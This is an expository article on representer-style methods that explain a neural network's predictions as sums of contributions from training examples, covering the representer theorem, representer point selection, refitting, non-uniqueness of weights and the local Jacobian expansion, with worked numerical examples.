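# Representer-style explanations of neural networks and their linearity assumptions

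## What does it mean to explain a prediction by training examples?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs agree with the labels on a set of training examples. Because these parameters are hard to interpret, some methods instead explain the network's output for a particular input in terms of the training examples. Representer-style methods, for example, write the output as a sum over the training examples, each contributing a weight times its similarity to the input.

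Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort explanation methods for language networks by what they communicate to a person. Some methods pick out the input words that mattered most, and others look for an input that would have made the model predict wrongly. Another group, "influential examples", identifies the training examples that influenced the prediction. But "influenced" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a classifier works.

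### A classifier and its last layer

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to name the animal in a photograph. They started with ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, and trained it further on Animals with Attributes, a collection of labelled animal photographs. It reached over 90 percent accuracy on test photographs, which were kept out of the training set.

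For each photograph x, such a network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each species. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two species and logits of 2 for antelope and 3 for deer, the probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.73. The loss measures how bad that prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which here is about 1.3 if the animal is an antelope and 0.3 if it is a deer. Training moves the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples, often with an added penalty on large parameters. A stationary point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of this whole objective is zero.

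Most classifiers end in the same way, with a plain matrix multiplication, and this allows a convenient split:

f(x) = Wφ(x)

The feature extractor φ consists of all layers before the last one. It turns the photograph into a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers. The last layer W is a matrix with one row per species. The logit for antelope is the inner product of the antelope row with φ(x), which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. All the nonlinear processing happens in φ, which may have one layer or a hundred.

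The network of Yeh and colleagues misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. Their method ranks training photographs by how much each raises or lowers a logit. For all 12 photographs mistaken for deer, the same four training photographs were among those that lowered the antelope logit most. Antelopes are visible in all four, but the labels name another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

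### Similarity, contribution and removal

A person who asks why the network classified an antelope as a deer might want to know which training photographs have features close to those of the test photograph. This is a question about similarity, and its answer doesn't depend on the labels or the last layer.

Alternatively, the question may be how the antelope logit of one trained network divides among the training examples. The answer is then a list of positive and negative contributions that add up to the logit. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) calls this adding-up requirement the efficiency axiom.

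The person may instead want to know what would have happened without a certain photograph. The removal effect is the change in the prediction when one deletes an example and retrains the network. It compares the existing network with one that usually has not been trained. Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation, so many researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, which use gradients and the inverse matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Tsai and colleagues point out that statisticians designed influence functions for convex models, whose loss surface has a single valley, and that deep networks are not convex.

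The three answers can differ even in a simple linear model, without any approximation. Suppose the model has one feature and one weight w, and is trained on ten photographs of antelopes that all have feature value 1 and target output 1. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus w², which gives w = 10/11, so a new photograph with feature value 1 gets the output 0.91. All ten examples have a similarity of 1 to the new photograph, and by symmetry each contributes 1/11, or about 0.09. Retraining without one of them lowers the weight to 9/10 and the output to 0.90, a removal effect of about 0.009. The contribution is ten times as large as the removal effect because the contributions of the nine remaining photographs each rise from 1/11 to 1/10. An example with many near-copies in the training set can therefore have a sizeable contribution even though removing it barely changes the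 output.

Yeh and colleagues compared the corresponding measures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Contributions and influence functions tracked the class of the training images, but Euclidean distance did not. For the test image in question, both contributions and influence functions marked dogs as helpful and horses as harmful. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a wide gap between the classes, however, the influence function was exactly zero for every training point, while the contributions picked out points of both classes near the boundary. Yeh and colleagues treat the zeros as a weakness of influence functions. It is at least as natural to attribute them to the quantity being estimated, which is the change in test loss when a training point is deleted. When the classes lie far apart, deleting a single point hardly changes that loss.

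### Kernels

Contributions need a measure of similarity, and the standard one is a kernel. In the definition of Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, a kernel is a function of two inputs that equals an inner product of their feature vectors:

K(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x')

This is the last-layer kernel when φ gives the features of a network's penultimate stage. We can also define a kernel without naming any features. A symmetric function K is a kernel if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Every inner product meets this condition, because the double sum is then the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ). Conversely, every function that meets it is an inner product in some feature space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. A common example is the Gaussian kernel, which decays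 with the squared distance between two inputs. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that different kernels amount to different notions of similarity.

An inner product is an imperfect measure of similarity because it grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their alignment. For example, a photograph with the feature vector (1, 0) has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 3 with a photograph at (3, 0). A training example with an unusually long feature vector may therefore score high against many inputs, including some that a person would not think it resembles.

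Hofmann and colleagues give a small classifier that shows how a kernel connects features to examples. Average the feature vectors of the positive class, average those of the negative class, and assign a new input to the class with the nearer mean. Apart from a constant, the score is w·φ(x), where w is the positive mean minus the negative mean. Writing out the two means gives

w·φ(x) = (1/n₊) Σ₊ K(xᵢ, x) − (1/n₋) Σ₋ K(xᵢ, x)

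where the sums run over the n₊ positive and the n₋ negative examples. The left side is linear in the features. The right side is a sum over training examples, with weight 1/n₊ or −1/n₋ on each. They are the same function, and the rewriting works because w is itself a weighted sum of training feature vectors. In this classifier w has that form by construction. A vector that comes out of an optimisation need not have it.

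### The classical representer theorem

The representer theorem gives conditions under which it does. Fix a kernel, and with it the features φ. Among all functions f(x) = w·φ(x), look for one that minimises

C(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖w‖)

Here C is any cost that depends on f only through its values at the n training points (the labels are built into it), and g is a strictly increasing function of the length of w. Then every minimiser has the form

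f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

The number αᵢ is the example weight of training example i. It is the same for every test input, and αᵢK(xᵢ, x) is the example's contribution at x. *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (Kimeldorf and Wahba, 1971) proved the representer theorem for squared errors with a squared penalty. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended it to arbitrary costs and every strictly increasing g.

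The proof splits w into a weighted sum of the training feature vectors and a remainder v at right angles to all of them. At a training point xⱼ the output is w·φ(xⱼ), and v adds nothing to it because v·φ(xⱼ) = 0. Removing v therefore leaves the cost C unchanged. If v is nonzero, removing it also makes w shorter, by Pythagoras, which lowers the penalty, so a minimiser must have v = 0.

The last step depends on the penalty. Without it, w could include a remainder that has no effect on the training outputs but changes the outputs on new inputs, and no training example would account for that change. Schölkopf and colleagues also treat models with a constant offset outside the penalty. The offset remains as a separate term that belongs to no example. The cost doesn't have to be convex, because the result holds for every function that attains the global minimum, even if there are many local minima.

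A deep network fails these conditions in two ways. First, the theorem requires features that are fixed before optimisation begins. In the notation of lecture slides from Princeton University, both models compute y = wᵀφ(x), but φ is fixed in a kernel machine and learned along with w in a network. The proof takes v to be orthogonal to the training feature vectors, and it needs those vectors to stay fixed, but they change if training also alters φ. Second, the theorem covers global minimisers, and Yeh and colleagues note that a global minimum of a deep network's loss is difficult, if not impossible, to find. Their own result, representer point selection, avoids both problems because it needs only a stationary point and uses the features as they are after training.

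### Three senses of "linear"

Tsai and colleagues describe the approach as treating a deep network "as a linear machine on top of a learned feature map". In this literature, the word "linear" is used for three different claims, and some are much better supported than others.

The output is linear in the last-layer features of any network that ends in a matrix multiplication. This follows from the architecture, so it holds even if the parameters are random. It does not make the output linear in the pixels, because the feature map φ is nonlinear. For example, the logits for the average of two photographs are generally not the average of the two photographs' logits.

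The output may also be linear in the training examples, meaning that it equals Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x). This holds at a stationary point if the training objective includes a squared penalty on the last layer. It isn't guaranteed if the network stopped training early or trained without the penalty. Even when the formula holds, each example's contribution depends on the others, because the whole training set jointly determines the example weights αᵢ. In the model with ten antelope photographs, the output was a sum of ten equal terms, but removing one photograph changed all the remaining terms.

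Treating a network as linear in all its parameters is an approximation. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two parameters, and its output is 1 when a = b = 1 and x = 1. If both parameters increase by 1 percent, the output rises to 1.0201, while a linear estimate from the gradient gives 1.02. If both parameters double, the output is 4, while the linear estimate is 3. The estimate is good while the parameters stay near the point where the gradient was taken. Within that range, the gradients of the output can serve as features. Their inner product at two inputs is the tangent kernel, which Tsai and colleagues use to include the layers that the last-layer kernel leaves out.

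### The frozen-feature assumption

People who read a representer-style sum as an account of what the training examples did to the network often rely on the further assumption that the features would have been the same with different examples. None of the three kinds of linearity implies this frozen-feature assumption. If all layers of a deep network are trained together to a stationary point, with a squared penalty on the last layer, the sum over examples is exact, even though each training photograph may have helped to shape φ. The sum may be inexact even when the assumption holds, for example if the feature extractor was fixed in advance but training of the last layer stopped halfway.

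The assumption of fixed features matters a great deal for removal but little for similarity and contribution, which concern a single trained network with whatever features it has. If an example shaped the features, that part of its effect has no separate term in the sum. It is spread over all the similarities K(xᵢ, x), including those between the test input and other examples. Comparing two methods may not reveal the problem either. When Yeh and colleagues compared their method's contributions with influence functions on the animal photographs, they computed the influence functions with every layer but the last held fixed, so the features were fixed in both methods.

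In the antelope case, they conclude that photographs of a small antelope with a larger animal, labelled as the larger animal, led the network to suppress the antelope class. They propose removing such photographs from the dataset or allowing several labels per photograph. The contributions are good evidence for part of this conclusion, namely that the four photographs add large negative terms to the sum in the trained network. But the proposed remedy would produce a different network, whose feature extractor would have learned from different data. That extractor might represent a small antelope beside an elephant quite differently, which would change the similarities as well as the weights.

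## How can a deep network's output be written as a sum over its training examples?

The classical representer theorem does not cover deep networks, so Yeh and colleagues' method, representer point selection, decomposes only the last layer. That layer is a linear model, and if training penalises its squared weights, the sum over training examples follows from a few lines of calculus.

### From a zero gradient to a sum

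Let Lᵢ be the loss on training example i, and let f(xᵢ) = Wφ(xᵢ) be the network's logits for it. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training examples, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the last layer.

At a stationary point the gradient of this objective is zero in every parameter, including the entries of W. The penalty has the gradient 2λW, so

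(1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0

The matrix W affects Lᵢ only through the logits Wφ(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the gradient of Lᵢ in W is therefore the derivative of the loss in the logits, multiplied by the feature vector:

∂Lᵢ/∂W = (∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The superscript T turns the feature vector into a row, which gives the product the same shape as W. Substituting this into the previous equation and solving for W gives

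W = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ, where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)

Multiplying both sides by the features φ(x) of any input x then gives the result:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x)

The similarity in this sum is the last-layer kernel. Because f(x) has one entry per class, so does the example weight αᵢ. For class j, that entry is αᵢⱼ, and example i contributes αᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) to the logit. Yeh and colleagues call this contribution the representer value. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey that repeats the derivation, uses that name for αᵢ alone.

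Yeh and colleagues interpret αᵢ as example i's resistance to shrinking W. If training minimised only the penalty, W would be zero. W is nonzero at the stationary point because shrinking it slightly would raise the average loss by as much as it lowered the penalty. Example i contributes αᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ to W.

Many networks also add a constant offset to each logit. If the penalty covers the offset, one can treat it as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, which adds 1 to every kernel value. Otherwise, the offset remains a separate term that isn't attributed to any training example, as in the classical theorem.

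### A calculation with three examples

Suppose a model has two features and a single output. Its three training examples have the feature vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the labels 1, 1 and −1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label, and its derivative with respect to the output is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. If 2λn = 1, the example weight is the label minus the output, αᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ).

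Write W = (a, b). The outputs on the three examples are a, a + b and b, and the formula for W becomes two equations:

a = (1 − a) + (1 − a − b)

b = (1 − a − b) + (−1 − b)

They simplify to 3a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 0, so W = (0.75, −0.25). A test point with the features (1, 0.5) therefore scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The table shows how much each example contributes to this score.

| Features | Label | Output after training | Example weight | Kernel value with the test point | Contribution |
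|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

The contributions add up to 0.625, as they should. The example at (0, 1) has the largest weight in absolute value because the model fits it worst. But the example at (1, 1) contributes twice as much to this prediction because it is more similar to the test point. At a different test point, the weights would stay the same but the ranking of the contributions could change. For a test point at (0, 1), the contributions are 0, 0.5 and −0.75, so the example with the negative label has the largest contribution in absolute value.

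The method needs a penalty, as the same example shows. With λ = 0, training would give W = (4/3, −2/3), and the labels minus the outputs would be −1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. When each of these errors is multiplied by its example's feature vector, the products add up to zero, as they must at any stationary point without a penalty, so multiplying that sum by a constant cannot give W.

Training also has to reach a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective in W is zero. If it stopped at W = (0.7, −0.2), the model would score the test point at 0.6, while the sum over examples would be 0.65. In general, the output minus the sum equals Gφ(x)/(2λ), where G is the gradient that remains when training stops. With λ = 0.001, a value that Yeh and colleagues used, dividing by 2λ multiplies any remaining gradient by 500. This is why they call for a stationary point "with high precision" and finish training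 with a more exact optimiser. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when ordinary training ends.

### Only the last layer has to be stationary

Yeh and colleagues state their theorem for a stationary point of the whole network, but their proof requires only that the gradient of the loss with respect to W is zero. The parameters of the feature extractor can therefore have any values. A researcher could leave them at their random starting values, copy them from another network or train them together with W. The sum is exact once W has reached a stationary point for those features.

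The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the features arose. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the calculation could be raw measurements or the output of a hundred trained layers, and the contributions would be the same. An exact sum is also no evidence that the features are good. The contributions add up just as well in a network with random features, where a high kernel value may not correspond to any similarity a person would recognise.

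The formula for W follows directly from the gradient being zero, unlike in the classical proof, so it holds at any stationary point, including a poor local minimum. But the loss must be differentiable, whereas the classical theorem allows arbitrary loss functions.

### Positive and negative contributions

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its contribution to the class's logit is positive, and inhibitory if it is negative. A contribution is large only if both the example weight and the kernel value are large. Yeh and colleagues consider the inhibitory examples the main advantage of their method, because they can help explain why a network did not predict a certain class.

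For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the weights have a simple form. The derivative of the loss in the logit of class j is the predicted probability pᵢⱼ minus yᵢⱼ, where yᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the correct label and 0 otherwise. Hence

αᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn)

Suppose the network gives a training photograph a probability of 0.27 for antelope and 0.73 for deer. If the photograph is labelled antelope, its weight is 0.73/(2λn) for antelope and −0.73/(2λn) for deer. If it is labelled deer, its weight is −0.27/(2λn) for antelope and 0.27/(2λn) for deer. An example always has a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for the others. The weights are close to zero if the network gives the right label a probability close to 1.

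The sign of a contribution also depends on the kernel value. In the three-example model, a test point at (1, −1) has a kernel value of −1 with the example at (0, 1), so that example's negative weight gives a positive contribution. This can't happen in many image networks, because their feature extractor ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their kernel values are therefore never negative, and every training photograph is excitatory for its own class and inhibitory for all others, whatever the test photograph. The sign then shows only whether the training photograph is labeled with that class, and any further information is in the size of the contribution.

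The sum divides each logit into contributions from the training examples. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) writes each contribution as a loss derivative at the training example times a similarity. There is no loss term for the test input, so its correct label plays no part. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that it is unclear how to use the representer method to explain the loss on a test example. That loss is a nonlinear function of all the logits.

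Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and each difference can be written as a sum of contributions from the training examples. To explain why a network preferred deer to antelope, one can subtract each example's contribution to the antelope logit from its contribution to the deer logit. A training photograph labelled zebra lowers both logits, but if the network assigns that photograph a higher probability of antelope than of deer, the photograph lowers the antelope logit more and so favours deer. Ranking examples by their contributions to the antelope logit alone can miss this, because a photograph that lowers both logits equally does not affect the choice between them.

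The method suits linear classifiers fitted to a finished network, because the network's features stay fixed during the fitting. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. They fitted linear probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input, to predict an animal's sex, and split the probes' outputs into contributions from the training images. Images of blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from females, were overrepresented among the images that contributed. One would expect this from the formula for the weights, which gives large weights to examples that the classifier fits poorly. Some of the probes were support vector machines, whose loss is flat for examples classified correctly by more than the margin. The derivative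 of the loss is zero for these examples, so their weights are also zero and only the remaining examples, called support vectors, contribute.

### Refitting a network that is already trained

Madsen and colleagues distinguish intrinsic methods, which rely on a model designed to be interpretable, from post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. Representer point selection can be either. It is intrinsic when a developer includes the penalty from the start and trains to a stationary point, because each of the network's outputs is then already a sum of contributions from the training examples. Yeh and colleagues argue that this does not sacrifice accuracy, because such penalties are common anyway. In their paper's published conference reviews, one reviewer asked for accuracy figures on networks trained this way.

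Most existing networks do not meet the conditions. Retraining the whole network with the penalty could lead to a different stationary point, and the new network might behave differently from the one that needed explaining. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit only the last layer to reproduce the original network's outputs. They run every training example through the network and record its features and its probabilities qᵢⱼ. Then, starting from the original last layer, they adjust W to minimise the average cross-entropy between these probabilities and the new ones, plus λ‖W‖². This objective is convex in W, so it has no poor local minima.

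Without the penalty, this loss would be lowest where the new probabilities equal the old ones, a property Yeh and colleagues call "suitable". The penalty moves the minimum away from exact agreement. With a small λ the two sets of probabilities can be arbitrarily close, but the refit may take longer. The result is a surrogate that shares the original network's features but has its own last layer. The documentation of a later software version, DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, also uses "surrogate" for the refitted layer. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) object that the method explains this modified model and not the original one.

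Refitting also changes the meaning of the weights. The original network's probabilities take the place of the labels, so the formula becomes

αᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn)

where pᵢⱼ is now the refitted model's probability. Suppose that the original network gives a training photograph a 0.90 probability of antelope. If the refitted model gives it 0.85, its weight for antelope is positive. If the refitted model gives it 0.95, the weight is negative, even if the label is antelope. The labels enter only indirectly, through their effect on the original network. Where that network was confident and correct, its probabilities are close to the labels and the penalty usually makes the refitted model less confident, so the signs mostly come out as they would with labels. They are least predictable for ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, which are often the ones of interest.

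The refit also works for hidden layers. One can treat a layer's units as outputs and refit the weights leading into them to reproduce the units' original activations, which gives a sum over training examples for each unit. For layers that end in a ReLU, Yeh and colleagues give a second suitable loss.

### The experiments of 2018

As a first check, Yeh and colleagues refitted the last layer of VGG-16, a pretrained image network, on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001. The procedure took less than a minute. They computed each photograph's probabilities both from the refitted model's logits and from the sums over examples. The correlation between the two was almost 1 for both training and test photographs.

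The correlation mainly checks that the refit converged, because both sets of probabilities come from the refitted model and the theorem makes them equal at a stationary point whatever the features are. It is a lenient check even of convergence, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where large changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. With two classes, for example, a gap of 8 between the logits gives a probability of 0.9997 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Testing whether the sums describe the original network would require comparing them with its outputs from before the refit.

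In a second experiment, Yeh and colleagues used the example weights to find wrong labels. They flipped 40 percent of the training labels and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was only 0.55. A simulated user then checked the training examples, starting with those whose weight for their own label was largest, and corrected any wrong labels before retraining. Over five random splits of the data, this order uncovered about as many wrong labels as an order based on influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. Both did better than a random order.

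One of the conference reviewers doubted that a large contribution makes a wrong label more likely. With cross-entropy loss, an example's weight for its own label is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The weight is large when p is low, which happens with wrong labels but also with correctly labelled photographs that look unusual. Sorting the training examples by their loss, −log p, gives exactly the same order, so a user could have obtained the list without dividing any prediction among the examples. The experiment therefore supports using the weights to debug datasets, but it does not test the kernel or the decomposition of a deep network.

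Test accuracy is also an uncertain measure of such a ranking. Another reviewer noticed that, in the version under review, checking examples in the order given by influence functions had corrected more labels than random checking after 15 percent of the data, but had led to lower accuracy. Sui and colleagues later repeated the test on automobiles and horses, using a ResNet, a deep network, with 20 to 30 percent of the labels flipped. The original method again clearly outperformed random checking. Their version of it scored each example by the size of its contribution to its own prediction, which also depends on the length of its feature vector.

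In the best-known result, all 12 antelopes mistaken for deer shared four inhibitory training photographs labelled as other animals. The network also predicted deer for one of these four. Yeh and colleagues inferred that the antelopes it misclassified in the training set should mostly be mistaken for deer too. It had misclassified 8 of the 863 antelope training photographs, 6 of them as deer.

This confirms that the network confuses the two animals, but not that the four photographs cause the confusion. Antelopes and deer look alike, so a network might confuse them even without mislabelled photographs. The negative weights do not come directly from the labels, because Yeh and colleagues had refitted the last layer to the network's own probabilities. These weights mean that the refitted model gives the photographs a higher probability of antelope than the original network did. The ranking covers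 only the antelope logit, so it does not show how much the same photographs lowered the deer logit. The shared photographs are still a good reason to inspect the labels, and several of the reviewers thought the method would be most useful for this.

Other comparisons relied on inspecting images. For a photograph of a rhino, the method identified similar-looking elephants and zebras as inhibitory examples, while Yeh and colleagues considered none of the results from influence functions useful. One reviewer objected that viewers had to come up with the explanation themselves, and asked for heatmaps of the relevant parts of the image. Another proposed removing the training photographs with the largest contributions, retraining the model, and recording when the prediction changed.

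The paper partly meets the request for heatmaps by differentiating both sides of the sum with respect to the pixels of the test photograph. This splits the photograph's sensitivity map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects a logit, into one map per training example. For a photograph of a zebra, the map for a training photograph with a clear view of the face was concentrated on the face, while other maps gave more weight to the background. Nolting and colleagues marked the relevant regions in both the test and the training images. In photographs of female gorillas nursing an infant, part of the relevance fell on the infant, which suggests that the probe may have used the infant as a shortcut for recognising females.

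The clearest advantage of representer point selection was speed. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds to score all training examples for one test photograph, while representer point selection took 0.10 seconds after a one-time refit of about 7 seconds. For 50 test photographs, the totals are 3.7 hours and about 12 seconds. Representer point selection is faster because each contribution requires only an inner product of two feature vectors and a multiplication by a known weight. Influence functions also gave exactly zero for every training example on more than 30 percent of the test photographs, so the examples could not be ranked. Representer contributions add up to the logit, so they can all be zero only if the logit is zero.

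The timings are for algorithms from 2018. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* reports that a later algorithm made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster, which would cut 267 seconds to less than a third of a second.

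## Does the sum describe the original network, and is it the only one?

In practice, the sum over examples usually describes a refitted copy of the last layer rather than the original layer. The copy's example weights come entirely from the remaining differences between its probabilities and the original network's.

### What the weights of a refitted copy measure

With softmax, each weight is the original network's probability minus the copy's, divided by 2λn. If the original and the copy agree exactly on an example, its weight is therefore zero, however much the example mattered in the original training.

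Where the copy fails depends on λ. A strong penalty pulls W towards zero and makes the copy's probabilities nearly equal for all classes. Every photograph the original network classified with near certainty then has about the same weight for its class, so the ranking depends mostly on the kernel. With a weak penalty, the copy's probabilities stay close to the original's. The largest errors are on photographs near the boundary between classes, where a small change in the logits changes the probabilities most. With two classes, for example, a shift in the logits that moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.01 moves a probability of 0.999 by only about 0.00004.

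The strength of the penalty can change the ranking, as in the model with three training examples at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Trained without a penalty, it had W = (4/3, −2/3). Suppose a user refits it to its own outputs with squared error and a penalty. Each training example's weight is then the original output minus the refitted one, divided by 2λn. For a test point at (0.5, 1), if 2λn = 1, the example at (1, 0) contributes 0.29 and the example at (1, 1) contributes 0.25. If 2λn = 10, the order reverses, and they contribute 0.058 and 0.077. The contributions of all three examples add up to 0.125 with the weaker penalty and 0.070 with the stronger one, while the original model's output at this point is 0.

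Sui and colleagues observed the same dependence in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They explained one test photograph four times, with λ set to 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1, and listed the top three training photographs each time. The four lists contain eight different photographs, and the list for the smallest λ shares none with the other three.

The smallest λ should give the copy closest to the original network, but a small λ also magnifies any gradient that remains when the refit stops, by a factor of 50,000 at λ = 0.00001. The odd list could therefore come from either a more faithful copy or an unfinished refit.

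### Almost the same list for a whole class

With λ held fixed, Sui and colleagues found too little variation in which training examples were selected. Four test photographs with the same predicted class had the same top three training photographs, in the same order. In a recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, two quite different positive reviews also shared their top three training reviews. In another photograph comparison, three of the four training images that most supported one class were also among the four that counted most against the other.

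They explain the repetition by splitting each contribution into two factors, αᵢφ(xᵢ) and φ(x). The first depends only on the training example. If a few training examples have a large error and a long feature vector, they stay at the top of the ranking despite small differences between test photographs. In their classifier of horses and cars, the size of αᵢφ(xᵢ) correlated strongly with an example's place in the ranking.

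The lists also depend on the test features, and could not coincide if φ(x) pointed in very different directions for different photographs. In trained classifiers, the features of each class often cluster tightly around a single point, a tendency known as neural collapse, so the ranking can't vary much within a class.

In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, all 12 misclassified antelopes shared four inhibitory photographs. If photographs with the same predicted class generally receive nearly the same list, any 12 photographs classified as deer might have shared those four, including photographs of actual deer. Comparing the lists of the misclassified antelopes with those of correctly classified deer would show whether the four are specific to the misclassified antelopes.

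### Many weightings for one function

Even for a fixed copy, many different sets of weights add up to the same output. In the three-example model, penalised training on the labels gave the weights 0.25, 0.5 and −0.75, and W = (0.75, −0.25). The weights 0.75, 0 and −0.25 give the same W, because

0.75 × (1, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.75, −0.25)

Both sums therefore give the same score at every test point. At (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.625, the example at (1, 1) contributes 0.75 under the original weights, more than any other example, but nothing under the alternative weights.

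The weights can vary because the feature vectors satisfy (1, 0) − (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 0). Adding any number to the weights of the examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and subtracting it from the weight of the example at (1, 1) leaves W unchanged. If that number is 1, the weights at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) become 1.25, −0.5 and 0.25. The example at (0, 1), whose label is −1, now has a positive weight, and the example at (1, 1), whose label is 1, has a negative one. The function alone therefore does not determine whether an example is excitatory or inhibitory.

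Tsai and colleagues prove the general statement. The kernel values between all pairs of training examples form an n × n matrix K, whose null space is the set of vectors v for which Kv = 0. Adding any such v to the example weights does not change the function at any input, including inputs outside the training set. This is because if Kv = 0, the double sum Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is also zero. This sum is the squared length of Σᵢ vᵢφ(xᵢ), so that vector is zero, and so is its inner product with any φ(x).

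Whenever there are more examples than feature dimensions, the null space contains nonzero vectors. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, so with 50,000 training images, the weights for each class can vary in at least 47,952 independent directions. An example can have any weight if its feature vector is a weighted sum of the other examples' feature vectors.

The weights that Yeh and colleagues use, which come from the derivative of the loss, therefore need a justification beyond the function itself. Tsai and colleagues choose them because they capture how sensitive the loss is to the copy's prediction on each example. Another advantage is that each weight depends only on the example's own output and target, so two examples with identical features and labels always receive equal weights. An arbitrary choice from the null space could instead give all of their combined weight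 to one of them.

But these weights also depend on the procedure that produced W. Refitting to the original model's outputs with 2λn = 1 gives W = (0.75, −0.25), which is the same function that penalised training on the labels produced. The weights, however, are 0.58, 0.17 and −0.42, because the targets are different. At the test point (1, 0.5), the largest contributor is now the example at (1, 0) instead of the one at (1, 1). The weights describe a network's original training only if the developer used the penalty from the start; otherwise they describe a refit that the user ran afterwards.

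### A sum for the original last layer

Sui and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on λ by expanding the original last layer directly. They call their method the local Jacobian expansion. It starts from the trained last layer, W†, and assumes that the average gradient of the loss is close to zero there, without any penalty. One step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss slightly, leads to a nearby layer W*. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at W*, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at W*. A first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient then gives

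0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ + H(W† − W*)

Solving for W† gives

W† ≈ W* − (1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ

This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and jumps to its minimum. Multiplying by the features of a test input and dividing W* equally among the n training examples gives the sum:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ [W*φ(x)/n − (H⁻¹gᵢ)φ(x)/n]

The left side is the output of the original network, and the formula no longer contains λ.

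Sui and colleagues assume that the gradient is near zero, and they name early stopping as an exception. The formula also needs an invertible H, and they suggest adding a damping term if the loss is not convex. A softmax classifier also needs a damping term, because adding the same vector to every row of W leaves all probabilities unchanged, so H has no inverse.

A more serious problem is that the term W*φ(x)/n is the same for every training example. Over all n examples it adds up to W*φ(x), the output of the nearby layer. This output must be close to f(x), because the expansion is accurate only if W* is close to W†. The terms that differ between examples therefore add up to only (W† − W*)φ(x), which is small by design.

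In the three-example model trained without a penalty, W† = (4/3, −2/3) and the output at the test point (1, 0.5) is 1. If W* = W† + (0.03, 0), the output at the same point is 1.03.

| Training example | Equal share of W*φ(x) | Term specific to the example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.343 | −0.182 | 0.162 |
| (1, 1) | 0.343 | 0.152 | 0.495 |
| (0, 1) | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 |
| Sum | 1.03 | −0.03 | 1 |

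The specific terms are fairly large individually but nearly cancel. The example at (0, 1) has a specific term of zero but still receives about a third of the output. One could divide any number equally among the training examples this way, so the fact that the totals add up to the original output is weak evidence that they explain it.

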